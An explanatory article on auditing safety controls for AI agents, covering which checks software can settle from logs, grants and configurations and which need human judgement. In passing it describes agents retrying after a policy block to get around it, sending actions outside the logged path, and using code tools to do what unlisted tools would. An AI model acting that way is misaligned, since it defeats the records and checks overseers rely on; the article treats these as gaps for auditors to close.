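# Which AI-Agent Safety Controls Can Be Checked by Automated Evidence, and Which Need Human Procedural Audit

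## What is checked, and how auditors check it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, code execution and payment systems. Organisations that run agents put safety controls on them and make claims about those controls to customers, regulators and their own boards. They may claim, for example, that a person approves every outgoing message or that the agent cannot reach the payroll database. Software can do part of the checking of these claims by comparing records with a fixed rule. The rest is procedural audit, in which people read procedures, question staff, watch the work and judge whether it is good enough.

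*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose document agent may read the folder for one matter, summarise it and email documents. The model has no direct access to the mail system. It produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here one for sending email) and gives the arguments, such as the recipient and the attachment. The harness, the software around the model, passes the request to the mail system, returns the result to the model and usually writes the log. This logging matters a great deal in an audit because the harness belongs to the audited party, meaning the agent together with the organisation or team that runs it.

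A control is any technical or organisational measure for preventing, detecting or limiting harm. Most of what follows uses two examples. In the technical example, an authorization server, the system that issues permissions, gives the agent a credential that expires after an hour, so a thief who copies it, or an agent that keeps running after its task has ended, soon loses access. In the organisational example, one named manager decides whether the firm reports an incident to anyone outside. This makes one person responsible for the decision and keeps the team whose agent misbehaved from quietly making it alone.

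### The kinds of evidence

Controls leave traces of several kinds, and an auditor can rarely settle a claim with only one of them.

| Kind of evidence | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The settings that govern the agent and its tools | The server's credential lifetime: 3,600 seconds |
| Log | A running record that software writes as events happen | An entry for each credential issued and each request refused |
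| Receipt | A signed record of one action, from the agent's side or from the service that received it | A mail service's signed confirmation that it accepted one message |
| Test output | The result of a trial that someone ran on purpose | A request with a credential 61 minutes old, and the server's refusal |
| Document | A written policy, procedure, plan or minute | The incident procedure that names the manager |
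| Interview | What staff tell the auditor | The manager's account of her last decision |
| Observation | What the auditor sees people do | An incident drill, from the first alert to the decision |

Configurations, logs, receipts and test outputs count here as automated evidence because a machine collects them and can check them against a fixed rule. Procedural audit uses documents, interviews and observations. The two sometimes overlap in a single record. For example, a script can check the timestamp on a manager's decision in a ticketing system, but a person has to read any reasons she entered with it.

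Records also differ in when they are created. Zhao distinguishes the configuration declared before a run, the steps recorded during it, and the record of the finished run. An auditor can learn what an agent could do from its configuration, but needs a run record to learn what it did. In the invented firm, the list of tools lets the agent email any domain, although its task involves a single outside lawyer. The auditor can report this broad permission as a finding, but cannot tell from the list which emails the agent sent in March.

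It also matters who wrote each record. For one email in the same case, the authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user had approved a message to that recipient with that attachment. The agent's log shows the message being sent at 10:02:14. The mail gateway logged the delivery a second later, with a matching attachment fingerprint that it had computed itself. The agreement is persuasive because three separate systems wrote the records. If the harness had written all three, the auditor would have only one source.

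### Examine, interview, test

Much of the vocabulary for what an assessor does with such evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its guide SP 800-53A describes how to assess the security and privacy controls catalogued in SP 800-53. The current version is the fifth revision (NIST, 2022), which NIST amended with a patch release in November 2023. NIST notes that an organisation can use the guide to assess itself or have an independent third party do so. Following the guide therefore does not by itself make an assessment independent.

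The guide sorts what an assessor can look at into specifications, mechanisms, activities and individuals, as listed in the online notes *800-53a*. The written incident procedure is a specification, the expiry function in the authorization server is a mechanism, deciding about an incident is an activity, and the manager is an individual.

Auditors can examine, interview or test. An earlier revision of NIST SP 800-53A, reposted by CSDN, defines examining as reviewing, inspecting, observing, studying or analysing a specification, mechanism or activity, so reading a procedure and watching a drill both count as examination. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5* paraphrases the definition of an interview as a discussion with individuals or groups that helps the assessor understand how something operates or obtain evidence that a practice is real. Testing means exercising a mechanism or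 activity and comparing what it does with what it should do.

An assessor of the one-hour credential would use all three methods. She examines the lifetime setting and tests whether the server refuses an expired credential. She then asks an engineer whether there are exceptions, and the engineer mentions a second account with a permanent key, which somebody set up for overnight jobs. Neither the setting nor the test would have revealed this account.

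Some examinations can be automated, and some tests need people. A script can examine ten thousand settings in a minute, but testing the incident procedure means running a drill to see how people carry it out.

### Design and operation, occurrence and completeness

Auditors assess both a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would address the risk if everyone and everything worked as described, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether it actually worked throughout a stated period. Similarly, NIST says the purpose of SP 800-53A is to verify that controls are implemented, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired outcomes.

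A control's design and its operation can fail independently. Suppose an engineer raises the credential lifetime to thirty days during an outage in March and restores it a week later. An auditor who reads the configuration on 1 April finds a well-designed control and no sign of trouble. To judge its operation, she needs evidence that covers the whole month, such as the setting's change history or the issue and expiry times of every credential. A control can also operate exactly as designed but be poorly designed, for example if the system always enforces the one-hour limit but the agent can renew its own credential as often as it likes. The manager's procedure may be well designed but fail in operation if the year's one serious incident happens in a week when she is on leave and nobody has named a deputy.

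Evidence about a period usually consists of records, which can mislead in two ways. ISA 315, an international auditing standard written for financial statements, separates occurrence (the recorded event happened), which a fictitious sale violates, from completeness (every event was recorded), which an unrecorded debt violates. Zhao applies the same distinction to agents.

Auditors check occurrence and completeness in opposite directions. To check occurrence, an auditor starts with an entry in the log and looks for outside evidence that the event happened. If the log lists an email, for example, she checks whether the mail gateway delivered it. To check completeness, she starts with a source that the audited party does not write and looks for the matching entry in the log. If she samples only from the log, she can check a thousand entries without discovering that another is missing.

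In a later stage of Zhao's case, the agent's log lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway lists four. The three logged emails may all be genuine. The fourth does not prove misconduct, because the agent may have sent it outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway exposed the gap because it is a second writer, a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. Zhao notes that, by default, there is no such second record to compare with an agent's log.

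Completeness is also hard to check for the incident decision, because the manager's file holds only the incidents that somebody brought to her. An auditor has to find another list, perhaps of customer complaints or monitoring alerts, and trace a sample of its entries to the file.

### Three things that "automated" can mean

When a supplier calls a control automated, it helps to ask whether software enforces the control, collects evidence about it, or checks whether it works. Software can do all three for the one-hour credential. The server refuses expired credentials, its log records when each one began and ended, and a script flags any that lasted longer than an hour.

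But these don't always occur together. A server can enforce the limit without keeping a log, so the control may be working but nobody can show that it worked last month. A dashboard can gather every relevant event but leave a person to draw the conclusion. A machine can also reach a verdict on a control that people carry out. The manager makes the decision herself, but a script can check that each incident in the ticketing system has a decision under her name within the deadline. The script can't check whether she decided well.

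*Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring* (Takamura and Licata, 2025), a NIST draft, allows the verdict to be fully automated or reached through a hybrid process, in which a system detects a failure and authorised staff then verify it. The hybrid process catches false alarms but not failures the system misses, because staff verify only the failures it detects.

Some developers now want a language model to give the verdict as well, including on evidence that can't be checked with a fixed rule. In the master's thesis *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Bhaladhare (2026) built an audit agent with a library of 30 controls and had a model score each one from 0 to 5 in three invented deployments, making 90 assessments. The model matched the consensus of two human assessors in 81.1 per cent of cases, compared with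 72.2 per cent agreement between the two assessors themselves.

That result may favour the model, but the evidence was synthetic, and agreement with two people who differed on more than a quarter of the cases is weak proof that the model is right. Anyone can also read a fixed rule and rerun it on the same record, whereas a model's score is a judgement, so somebody has to check the model. The thesis keeps a way for a human to override the score.

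### Earlier attempts to automate assessment

Security assessors worked on this problem long before AI agents arrived. In September 2011 the US Office of Management and Budget approved a move from authorising federal systems every three years to authorising them continuously, which nobody could do by hand at that scale. Dempsey, Eavy and Moore (2017) wrote in *Automation Support for Security Control Assessments*, the first volume of the NIST series IR 8011, that manually assessing every control as often as needed was impractical and unrealistic for most organisations.

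Their method breaks each control into smaller parts, which they call determination statements, and automates the "test" method of SP 800-53A for the parts that allow it. A person specifies the desired state, software collects the actual state, and a defect check compares the two and treats any mismatch as a defect. For the credential, the desired state is a lifetime of at most 3,600 seconds, and the actual state is the lifetime currently set in the server's configuration. A machine can easily repeat this comparison every few minutes. But a person has to choose the limit, and if an hour is too long for an agent that moves money, the check will still pass.

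The 2017 volume was meant to support automated assessment of "most" of the controls in SP 800-53. Takamura and Licata are more cautious in the 2025 draft revision, describing automation as desired but not easily achieved. They offer a method for identifying which controls can be tested automatically. They also design the testing to begin after a system's initial assessment and authorisation, so it monitors a system that assessors have already judged once.

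Two researchers outside NIST, Montesino and Fenz (2011), asked in *Information Security Automation* how many of the more than 130 security controls an organisation has to manage could be automated. They worked from SP 800-53 and ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A follow-up by Montesino, Fenz and Baluja (2012), *SIEM‐based framework for security controls automation*, gives the figure as about 30 per cent. They counted a control as automatable if existing hardware and software tools could automate it, and sorted the automatable controls into ten groups that an organisation could manage from one central system for security events.

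Montesino and colleagues' 30 per cent figure concerns running controls more efficiently, whereas IR 8011 concerns checking them, so the figure is not the share of an audit that a machine can do. Either task can be automated without the other. For example, people carry out the control with the manager's deadline, but a script can still verify part of it. The figure also depends on the tools available in 2012.

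*Integration of Security Standards in DevOps Pipelines* (2021) examined which security activities in a different standard, known as 4-1, could run inside a DevOps pipeline, the automated chain that builds and releases software. It found that 38 per cent of the activities cannot be automated at all. For another 9 per cent, tools can gather findings for a person to decide on. Existing tools can partly carry out 14 per cent, and a further 8 per cent could in principle be automated. If those groups cover everything short of full automation, the remaining 31 per cent or so can be fully automated. That is close to the 2012 figure, but the similarity may be a coincidence because the two counts used different standards and definitions.

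The breakdown by type of work is more useful to an auditor than the totals. Security testing, such as vulnerability checks and port scans, was already well automated. Writing security requirements and guidelines could not be automated at all. Tasks such as architecture modelling fell in between, because a tool can draw or even generate the model but a person still has to approve it.

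## Turning a safety statement into a claim that can be checked

An auditor can't choose between a script and an interview until she knows exactly what the organisation is claiming. No record could count against "our agent is safe", because it contains no rule that an action could break. The firm with the document agent makes a more specific claim, "a person approves every external email", but it still doesn't specify whether a click in the chat window counts as approval, whether a person may approve ten emails at once, whether a two-line reply with no attachment is covered, or whether the claim applies to last year. Depending on these details, the same logs could show no violations in a month or hundreds.

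Companies publish statements with the same gaps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the agent asks for permission before "actions of consequence". The announcement gives making a purchase as an example but doesn't list the actions that count. In the same announcement, OpenAI says it trained the model to ask. Training makes asking more likely, but unlike a gate in the software, it doesn't block an action when the model fails to ask.

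Meta's agent Muse requires approval for more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks proceed if the user has already authorised them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). PPC Land, a trade publication, gives sending mail as an example of a sensitive action. An auditor would still need to know whether an email needs fresh approval if a permission that the user gave last week covers it. Meta has a reason not to ask every time, since its executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex.

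In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tried to verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers, using only the information released with them. Only 21 per cent were directly verifiable, and ambiguous wording was among the main reasons for failure. An auditor with inside access could settle some of the others, but access doesn't help with ambiguous wording. These claims concern models more than agents, for which there is often no public statement to test. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries on 30 widely used agents.

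### The four elements of an auditable claim

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, which fixes in advance what evidence leads to what verdict

The idea comes from professional assurance. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial audits, a practitioner asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and whether she can obtain the evidence. Access to evidence can depend on who is checking. If a supplier won't release its mail gateway's log, a claim that relies on the log may be auditable by the supplier's internal auditor but not by a customer.

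In Zhao's example, the firm's statement becomes a claim about a single month, March 2026.

| Element | In the public statement | In the March claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | None | Policy P-7, version 3 |
| Actions and period | "Every external email", with no dates | The agent's emails to outside addresses during March 2026, if they had a file attached |
| Records and writers | None | Agent log, written by the agent; grant log, written by the authorization server; delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
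| Decision rule | None | Supported if the delivery log is complete and every email in it complies with P-7; contradicted by one proven violation |

P-7 relies on grants, the permissions that the authorization server issues. Each external email with an attachment must be covered by a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and a grant that the agent obtains on its own behalf doesn't count. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together.

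The March claim is narrower than the firm's public one. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, so the agent could send hundreds of those without approval and still comply. An auditor who reports on the March claim should print the public one next to it, or readers will assume that she checked the broader claim.

The auditor and the firm have to agree on all this before anyone reads the records. Otherwise the firm could find an email that has a click in the chat window but no grant, and only then decide that clicks count.

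All three records also come from inside the firm. The operator supplies the agent log, the identity team exports the grant log, and the IT department exports the delivery log. Zhao treats the server and the gateway as independent because other teams run them. But those teams might share a director or an administrator account with the agent's developers. The auditor can check access lists for a shared account, but she has to ask people how much pressure a director could put on the other teams.

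### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

The decision rule for the March claim has three possible verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the required records show that an authenticated action within its scope violated the policy. If the violation is that something was missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

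Undecidable doesn't mean that the auditor ran out of time. It is a finding about the evidence, and Zhao takes it from an earlier framework for judging single actions. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five conditions for a defensible verdict on something an agent did:

| Condition | What the auditor has to establish |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened |
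| Lifecycle coverage | In what context it happened |
| Policy checkability | Whether it complied with the policy |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the evidence is trustworthy |

A record can look thorough and still fail one of these conditions. A log may show that the agent queried a database but leave out the query and the result, so the auditor can't reconstruct what happened. Or it may show that an agent read customer records and then sent an email, but omit that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor with only that log couldn't tell an ordinary email from a retry that got around the policy.

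Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field and none of the relevant entries contains it, nobody can decide from that record whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries there are. For example, nobody can use a log that doesn't record recipients to check whether an agent followed a rule about them.

Their evidence that such records are rare in practice is indirect. They scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 64 per cent of them in tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that projects with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but they didn't measure the records. They have more direct evidence that better records add little delay. Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls.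 Members of the same group built the tools used to get both results, and they haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

For everyday use they propose an Auditability Card, on which a developer discloses the following:

- which actions the system records
- which phases of a run it covers, such as approvals and retries
- which policies a machine can check from the records
- how far the records trace responsibility
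- what protects the records from changes
- what happens when logs are missing

An auditor can take much of the "records and writers" element from a completed card, but she still has to confirm that the records exist, because the developer fills in the card.

### The March emails, in five states of evidence

Zhao works through the March claim in five stages, called States A to E. Each gives the auditor a different set of evidence.

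In State A she has only the configuration, which includes an approval step but no record of what the agent sent, so she cannot tell whether the March claim is true. A firm that answers a question about approvals with a screenshot of its settings provides only State A evidence.

State B concerns the email tx-19. Three separate systems recorded its approval, sending and delivery, and their records agree. The grant was valid when the agent sent the email, so this email complied with P-7. The March claim isn't yet supported, because the auditor still has to match every other delivery that month to a grant.

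In State C, email tx-23 contradicts the March claim. The agent sent it, with an attachment, to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat interface under the account of a user called Alvarez, but no reference to a grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the gateway's hash of the attachment matches the agent's. The server's log is complete for the period when anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email.

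P-7 requires a grant, and the record shows only that the interface logged a click on "confirm" under Alvarez's account. The firm might object that the click means a person approved the email. That may be true in the everyday sense of its public statement, but it doesn't satisfy P-7. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, makes the same distinction. Under the draft, confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the system must tie them to a grant from the authorization server. The draft is unfinished and not binding, so the verdict rests on the firm's own policy.

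In State C, the server log is complete only if it goes back to the earliest time at which someone could have approved a grant that was still valid when the agent sent tx-23. A log that begins on 6 March wouldn't be enough, because a person can approve a grant well before the agent uses it. The log also can't have gaps, since the grant might have been approved during a missing hour.

In State D, the firm lost an hour of the server's log when it moved its storage. The agent's log entry for the email tx-31, sent during that hour, records no grant and lacks the correlation identifier, a label that links entries for the same action in different logs. No surviving record contains a grant for this email, but one may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable and reporting a violation would be a mistake.

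Under this rule, a firm that loses its logs gets a milder verdict than one that keeps them. Zhao proposes reporting the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict. That removes some of the incentive to lose logs, but probably not all of it, and Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the necessary evidence. A customer can settle this by contract, for instance by treating an undecidable verdict as a breach if the supplier had promised to keep the record.

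An auditor is also unlikely to be able to reconstruct a lost approval. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote which part. With all agent names removed, it attributed 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of the material correctly, compared with at most 4.2 per cent for the alternatives. Even perfect attribution would show only who wrote tx-31, not whether anyone had approved it. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) relies more on evidence made at the time. Its system produces a certificate for each action when it decides whether to allow it. Such a certificate could have shown whether tx-31 was approved, if someone had stored a copy separately from the lost log.

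In state E, the gateway lists the fourth email but the agent's log doesn't. The log has a valid signature, and each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so later edits should be detectable. As with tx-23, the server has no grant for the email, but this time the verdict is undecidable because P-7 covers only what the agent sends. The agent's own log showed that it had sent tx-23, while the fourth email came from an account that people also use, so the agent may not have sent it.

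To close these gaps, Zhao tells the firm to log the correlation identifier on every email and to have the gateway record which program sent each one. The gateway should also check for a grant before delivering an email. That check would have stopped tx-23 from leaving the firm, whereas the audit could only find it afterwards.

### Why one email can contradict the claim

Once the auditor has established the facts about tx-23, she can conclude that the March claim is false without checking any other email. Zhao proves this as Proposition 1, assuming that the agent and its team may leave actions out of their log but never invent one, that the gateway and the server accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent's team can't change those records. Under these assumptions, tx-23 happened in every version of March that fits the evidence. A complete grant log would contain any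 grant that covered tx-23, and there is none.

Supporting the claim is much harder. Suppose another agent sends 400 emails under P-7 in a month. If the auditor matches 399 of them to valid grants, she hasn't supported the claim, because the last email may be the violation. Even if she matches all 400, she also needs evidence that there was no 401st, since, as Zhao also proves, an unrecorded violation would leave the agent's own log unchanged. In practice, she has to show that email can leave the firm only through the gateway.

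If an auditor checks 40 of the 400 emails and finds one without a grant, the claim is contradicted. If she finds none, the claim remains undecidable, and she can report only that she found no exceptions. A financial auditor would often accept a sample like this, but she would be giving an opinion on whether errors are large enough to matter, and Zhao's method does not cover sampling or materiality. The problem is fairly easy to avoid for emails, because a script can compare all 400 with the grant log in seconds, but harder for controls that leave few machine-readable traces.

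The firm could instead claim, for example, that at least 99 per cent of the emails complied. One violation among 400 wouldn't contradict that. But the firm would have to choose this wording before anyone reads the records, and it would have to stop telling customers that a person approves *every* email.

A verdict of "contradicted" doesn't show how serious the problem is. One unapproved email in a month gets the same verdict as 400, and emailing a harmless brochure gets the same verdict as emailing a confidential contract. An auditor therefore has to report the number and nature of the violations alongside the verdict.

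The proof also assumes that the agent's log never records an action the agent didn't take. Only the log entry shows that the agent, and not a person using the same account, sent tx-23. If somebody could write false entries into the log, the contradiction would no longer be certain.

### Six common claims

Zhao applies the same questions to six claims that operators often make. The last claim refers to over-privilege, which means an agent has more permissions than its task needs.

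| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Run records that identify the same versions of the model, tools and controls as those in force | Whether documentation of the model covers the system's controls |
| "Every external action is logged." | A match, in both directions, with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
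| "A person approves every external transmission." | A valid, user-approved grant that covers each transmission and its details | What the approver understood; who is legally responsible |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy version in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures checked with another party's help, and a comparison with a record the agent doesn't write | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
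| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | Named versions, a simple baseline for each data source, and a rerun | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

Some of these claims need rewording before an auditor could support them. For example, signatures can expose a change to a log but can't prevent one, so a firm can reasonably claim that its logs are tamper-evident, but not tamper-proof.

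Following current guidance doesn't guarantee the necessary evidence, either. The later working-group version of the internet draft has seven minimum fields for each audit event. Zhao points out that these include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so a firm could log exactly what the draft requires and still be unable to show whether its agent followed P-7. The documentation claim has a similar problem. NIST's draft guidance on documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so a firm could follow it carefully without ever describing its approval step.

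### What a verdict leaves open

Zhao's case is invented, with no agent actually run, and nobody has tested the method on real claims. Zhao describes a test in which researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete fields or whole logs, and then measure how often auditors still reached the right verdict and how long each check took. Until someone runs this test, nobody knows how often two auditors with the same worksheet would agree, or how many ordinary claims would be undecidable.

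Even a reliable method would cover only part of what people care about. P-7 requires that a person approved this file for this recipient, but not that the file was suitable to send. If the attachment to tx-19 had contained another client's medical details, the email would still have complied with P-7. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to what they call structural policies, which a machine can check from recorded fields. They leave rules about meaning, such as a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer, as an open problem.

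A firm can sometimes replace a rule about meaning with a structural one. For example, it might require that every file from the client folder pass through a redaction tool before the agent sends it. A script can check whether the tool ran. But the tool may miss a name, so a person still has to read some of the files to find out whether the substitute rule works.

A person also has to read the claim itself. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examines records of how organisations settle disputed questions. It distinguishes whether a record has the required parts from whether its contents are specific enough to use, whether they are true, and whether the decision was right. Generic automated checks can establish only whether the parts are there. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records and ran them through a standard format check, which rejected every version that lacked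 a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all empty. Because Brandes chose the faults, these results don't show how often faulty real records would pass. But they suggest that if a firm put Zhao's worksheet into an online form with four compulsory boxes, the form would accept "see policy" in every box.

Finally, a verdict concerns the firm's policy, not the law. The contradiction over tx-23 doesn't establish that Alvarez did anything wrong, that anyone is liable, or that the firm broke a legal duty. A supported claim wouldn't show that the firm met its legal duties either, because P-7 might demand less than the law does. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically, but it doesn't specify which records would be enough to decide a claim like the one about March.

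## Sorting controls into automated, mixed and human checks

Once the claim is fixed in writing, the auditor has to decide how to check each part. A script can check some parts every night, while others need an afternoon with the people who do the work. If she relies too heavily on the script, she will report passes that mean very little, but checking too much by hand will take days of reading settings that software could compare in a second.

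She should sort the parts of a control separately. In the manager's incident decision, for example, a script can check the name and the deadline but not the decision itself.

### Five questions

For each part, the auditor asks:

1. Can she state the pass condition without judgement?
2. Does the control leave a record each time it operates, and also when it fails to?
3. Does someone other than the audited party write that record?
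4. Does the record measure the thing itself, or a proxy for it?
5. Does anyone have to decide that the control is adequate, or that the remaining risk is acceptable?

A part of a control belongs in the automated group if it has a fixed pass condition, an outside record directly shows both successes and failures, and an accountable person has already decided whether the control is adequate. It belongs in the human group if the pass condition is itself a judgement or if no useful record exists. The rest is mixed, meaning a script checks some of it and a person takes over at a known point.

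An auditor can test whether a pass condition needs judgement by asking whether two people, working separately from the same records, would reach the same result. They would agree on "every credential expires within 3,600 seconds of issue" but might disagree on "credentials expire promptly". A firm can nearly always replace a judgement with a number, such as "the filter blocks 95 per cent of the harmful prompts in our test set". A script can check that number, but choosing the prompts still takes judgement, and an auditor who never reads the test set has not checked that choice.

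Many controls record only their successes. A content filter logs the messages it blocks, but a harmful message it misses looks the same in the log as a harmless one. A shutdown switch that nobody has used leaves no record. The auditor then has to test the control or find another source, such as the manager's incident file, that lists the events the control should have caught.

If the operator's harness writes the record, a script can still compare it with the rule, but a pass shows only that the operator's record is consistent with the rule. For spending, the payment provider's statement is much better evidence than the agent's running total. When the operator's record is the only one, the check is mixed, because a person has to find out who could have changed or omitted entries.

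Asking whether a record is only a proxy sometimes leads to a better record that is just as easy to get. Suppose a firm sets its logging system to keep entries for 180 days, but the disk fills up after 40 and the system overwrites the oldest ones. A script that reads the setting will pass this control, but one that tries to retrieve an entry from 179 days ago will fail it. Other controls have no direct record. For example, a click on "approve" is a proxy for the approver's understanding, which no file contains.

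Nearly every control depends on somebody's decision that it is adequate, so disqualifying controls for that reason would leave the automated group almost empty. The sorting depends instead on whether someone has to make that decision again at each check. If the head of security approved a one-hour lifetime for the agent's credentials in January and wrote down her reasons, a script can check that limit every night. But if the agent starts moving money in June, she needs to reconsider the limit. A script that compares credential lifetimes won't detect that change, though another script could alert her whenever the agent gets a new tool.

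### Fifteen common controls

The table applies the five questions to controls that agent operators often rely on. It assumes the auditor can get records from systems the agent's own team doesn't control.

| Control | Check | What a machine can settle | What a person must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential expiry | Automated | Whether every credential expired within the hour, and whether the server refused expired ones | Whether an hour is short enough; whether any account bypasses the server |
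| Tool allowlist | Automated | Whether the deployed list matches the approved one; whether the agent called any other tool | Whether the agent needs each tool, and what a broad tool lets it do |
| Spending limit | Automated | Whether the payment provider's totals stayed under the limit | Whether the limit suits the task |
| Log retention | Automated | Whether entries from the whole required period are still retrievable | Whether the period is long enough; what the firm should delete sooner |
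| User access rights | Mostly automated | Whether each account belongs to a current employee with an approved role | Whether the employee's job needs that role |
| Version control | Mostly automated | Whether the model, instructions and tools in use match an approved change | Whether the reviewer thought about what the change could do |
| Network isolation | Mixed | Whether trial connections to forbidden addresses fail | Whether the trials cover every route out |
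| Action logging | Mixed | Whether the log and a second writer's record match in both directions | Whether an action could avoid both records |
| Human approval | Mixed | Whether a valid approval covered each action before it happened | Whether the approver understood the request and felt free to refuse |
| Harmful-output filter | Mixed | Whether the filter ran on every output; how it scored on a fixed test set | What counts as harmful; whether the number of misses is tolerable |
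| Shutdown | Mixed | How long the agent kept acting after the stop signal in a drill | Whether staff would use the switch in time; what a half-finished task could damage |
| Pre-release testing | Mixed | Whether the required tests ran on the version that went live | Whether the tests cover the risks of real use |
| Incident response | Mostly human | Whether the named manager recorded a decision before the deadline | Whether the decision was sound; whether staff can carry out the plan |
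| Supplier checks | Mostly human | Whether the supplier's certificate is current | Whether it covers the service in use; whether the weaknesses it lists matter |
| Risk acceptance | Human | Whether an authorised person signed, and whether the acceptance has expired | Whether the risk is acceptable |

Every control has questions in the right-hand column for a person to answer. For the automated controls, a person can answer them once and revisit them when something changes. For risk acceptance, the control consists of the person's answer, and the script checks only the paperwork.

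The tool allowlist is easy to check because "configuration, not model behavior" defines which tools a model can call, according to an SC Media guide to AI control points. A script can therefore read the permissions without predicting what the model will do. But if the list includes a tool that runs code, the agent may be able to write a program that does what an unlisted tool would do, and a script that compares two lists won't detect this.

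Spending limits can pass for a similar reason. If a firm limits each agent to €1,000 a day and runs 30 of them, it can lose €30,000 in a day without any agent exceeding its limit. A script can add up the whole firm's spending just as easily, but somebody first has to decide that the total matters.

Automated checks can cover more of incident response than it seems. HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, requires organisations to feed alerts from their AI systems into their monitoring and incident detection tools. An auditor can trigger a test alert and have a script confirm that it arrives. HITRUST also has the assessor examine the organisation's policies and determine whether the organisation's procedures cover how staff carry out each part of the requirement.

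No file is likely to show whether someone influenced a supplier check or other outside assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors to confirm that the people managing an organisation's AI systems don't influence or control the assessment of those systems. A script can extract the assessor's name and the date from a report, but the auditor has to talk to people and read the correspondence to find out whether the head of the AI team chose the assessor or asked for a less critical draft.

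### A procurement agent

In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) takes an invented agent that searches vendor catalogues, compares quotes and drafts purchase orders, and sorts its requirements by whether software can enforce them while the agent is working. The software can allow, deny, delay, escalate or change an action. An auditor needs to know which requirements can be verified afterwards, and these are not always the ones that software can enforce.

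Koch first rewrites each control as a tuple, a fixed list of seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For the rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders, the parts are as follows:

- a, who acts: the procurement agent
- x, the type of action: creating a purchase order
- r, the resource or outside effect that the control protects: the vendor record
- φ, the precondition: the vendor is on the approved list
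- δ, the control's decision: allow or deny
- ε, the evidence it produces: a signed trace of the decision
- o, the accountable owner: the procurement department

This exercise is useful for an auditor too, because an empty slot usually means the control is still vague. She should also add a slot for who writes the evidence, which the tuple lacks, because a trace signed by the agent's own harness may leave out some orders.

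Koch then rates how well software can enforce each control, using six criteria. A control rates highly if:

- someone must prevent the harm before the action happens
- a machine can observe the relevant context in advance
- the rule is crisp
- applying the rule takes little social or ethical judgement
- mistakes are hard to undo
- the system can log the outcome and attribute it clearly

The criteria about crisp rules, judgement and clear evidence matter just as much for verification. The criteria about preventing harm in advance and undoing mistakes matter less, because an auditor can check a rule a month later even if blocking the action would have been pointless. The context only has to be on record by the time of the audit.

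The first two columns below give Koch's five requirements and ratings. The other two apply the sorting questions to them.

| Requirement | Koch's rating for run-time enforcement | What a machine can verify afterwards | What a person must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders | High | Whether each order went to a vendor that was on the list that day | Whether the vendors deserve to be on it |
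| Purchases above €5,000 need human approval | High | Whether each larger order had an earlier approval from someone entitled to give it | Whether €5,000 is the right threshold; whether the approver looked |
| The agent may access only systems necessary for procurement | High to medium | Which permissions the agent had, and which it never used | Which systems are "necessary" |
| Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Whether each ranking came with an explanation, and whether complaints got a reply | Whether the ranking is fair and the explanations make sense |
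| All state-changing actions must be attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Whether each order in the purchasing system has a full trace, and whether a replay gives the same result | Which actions count as state-changing |

A high rating can leave a large gap. If an employee adds a shell company to the approved list, the agent can send it orders all year, and every order will pass the check. So the auditor has to verify who can edit the list and read the reasons for some of the additions.

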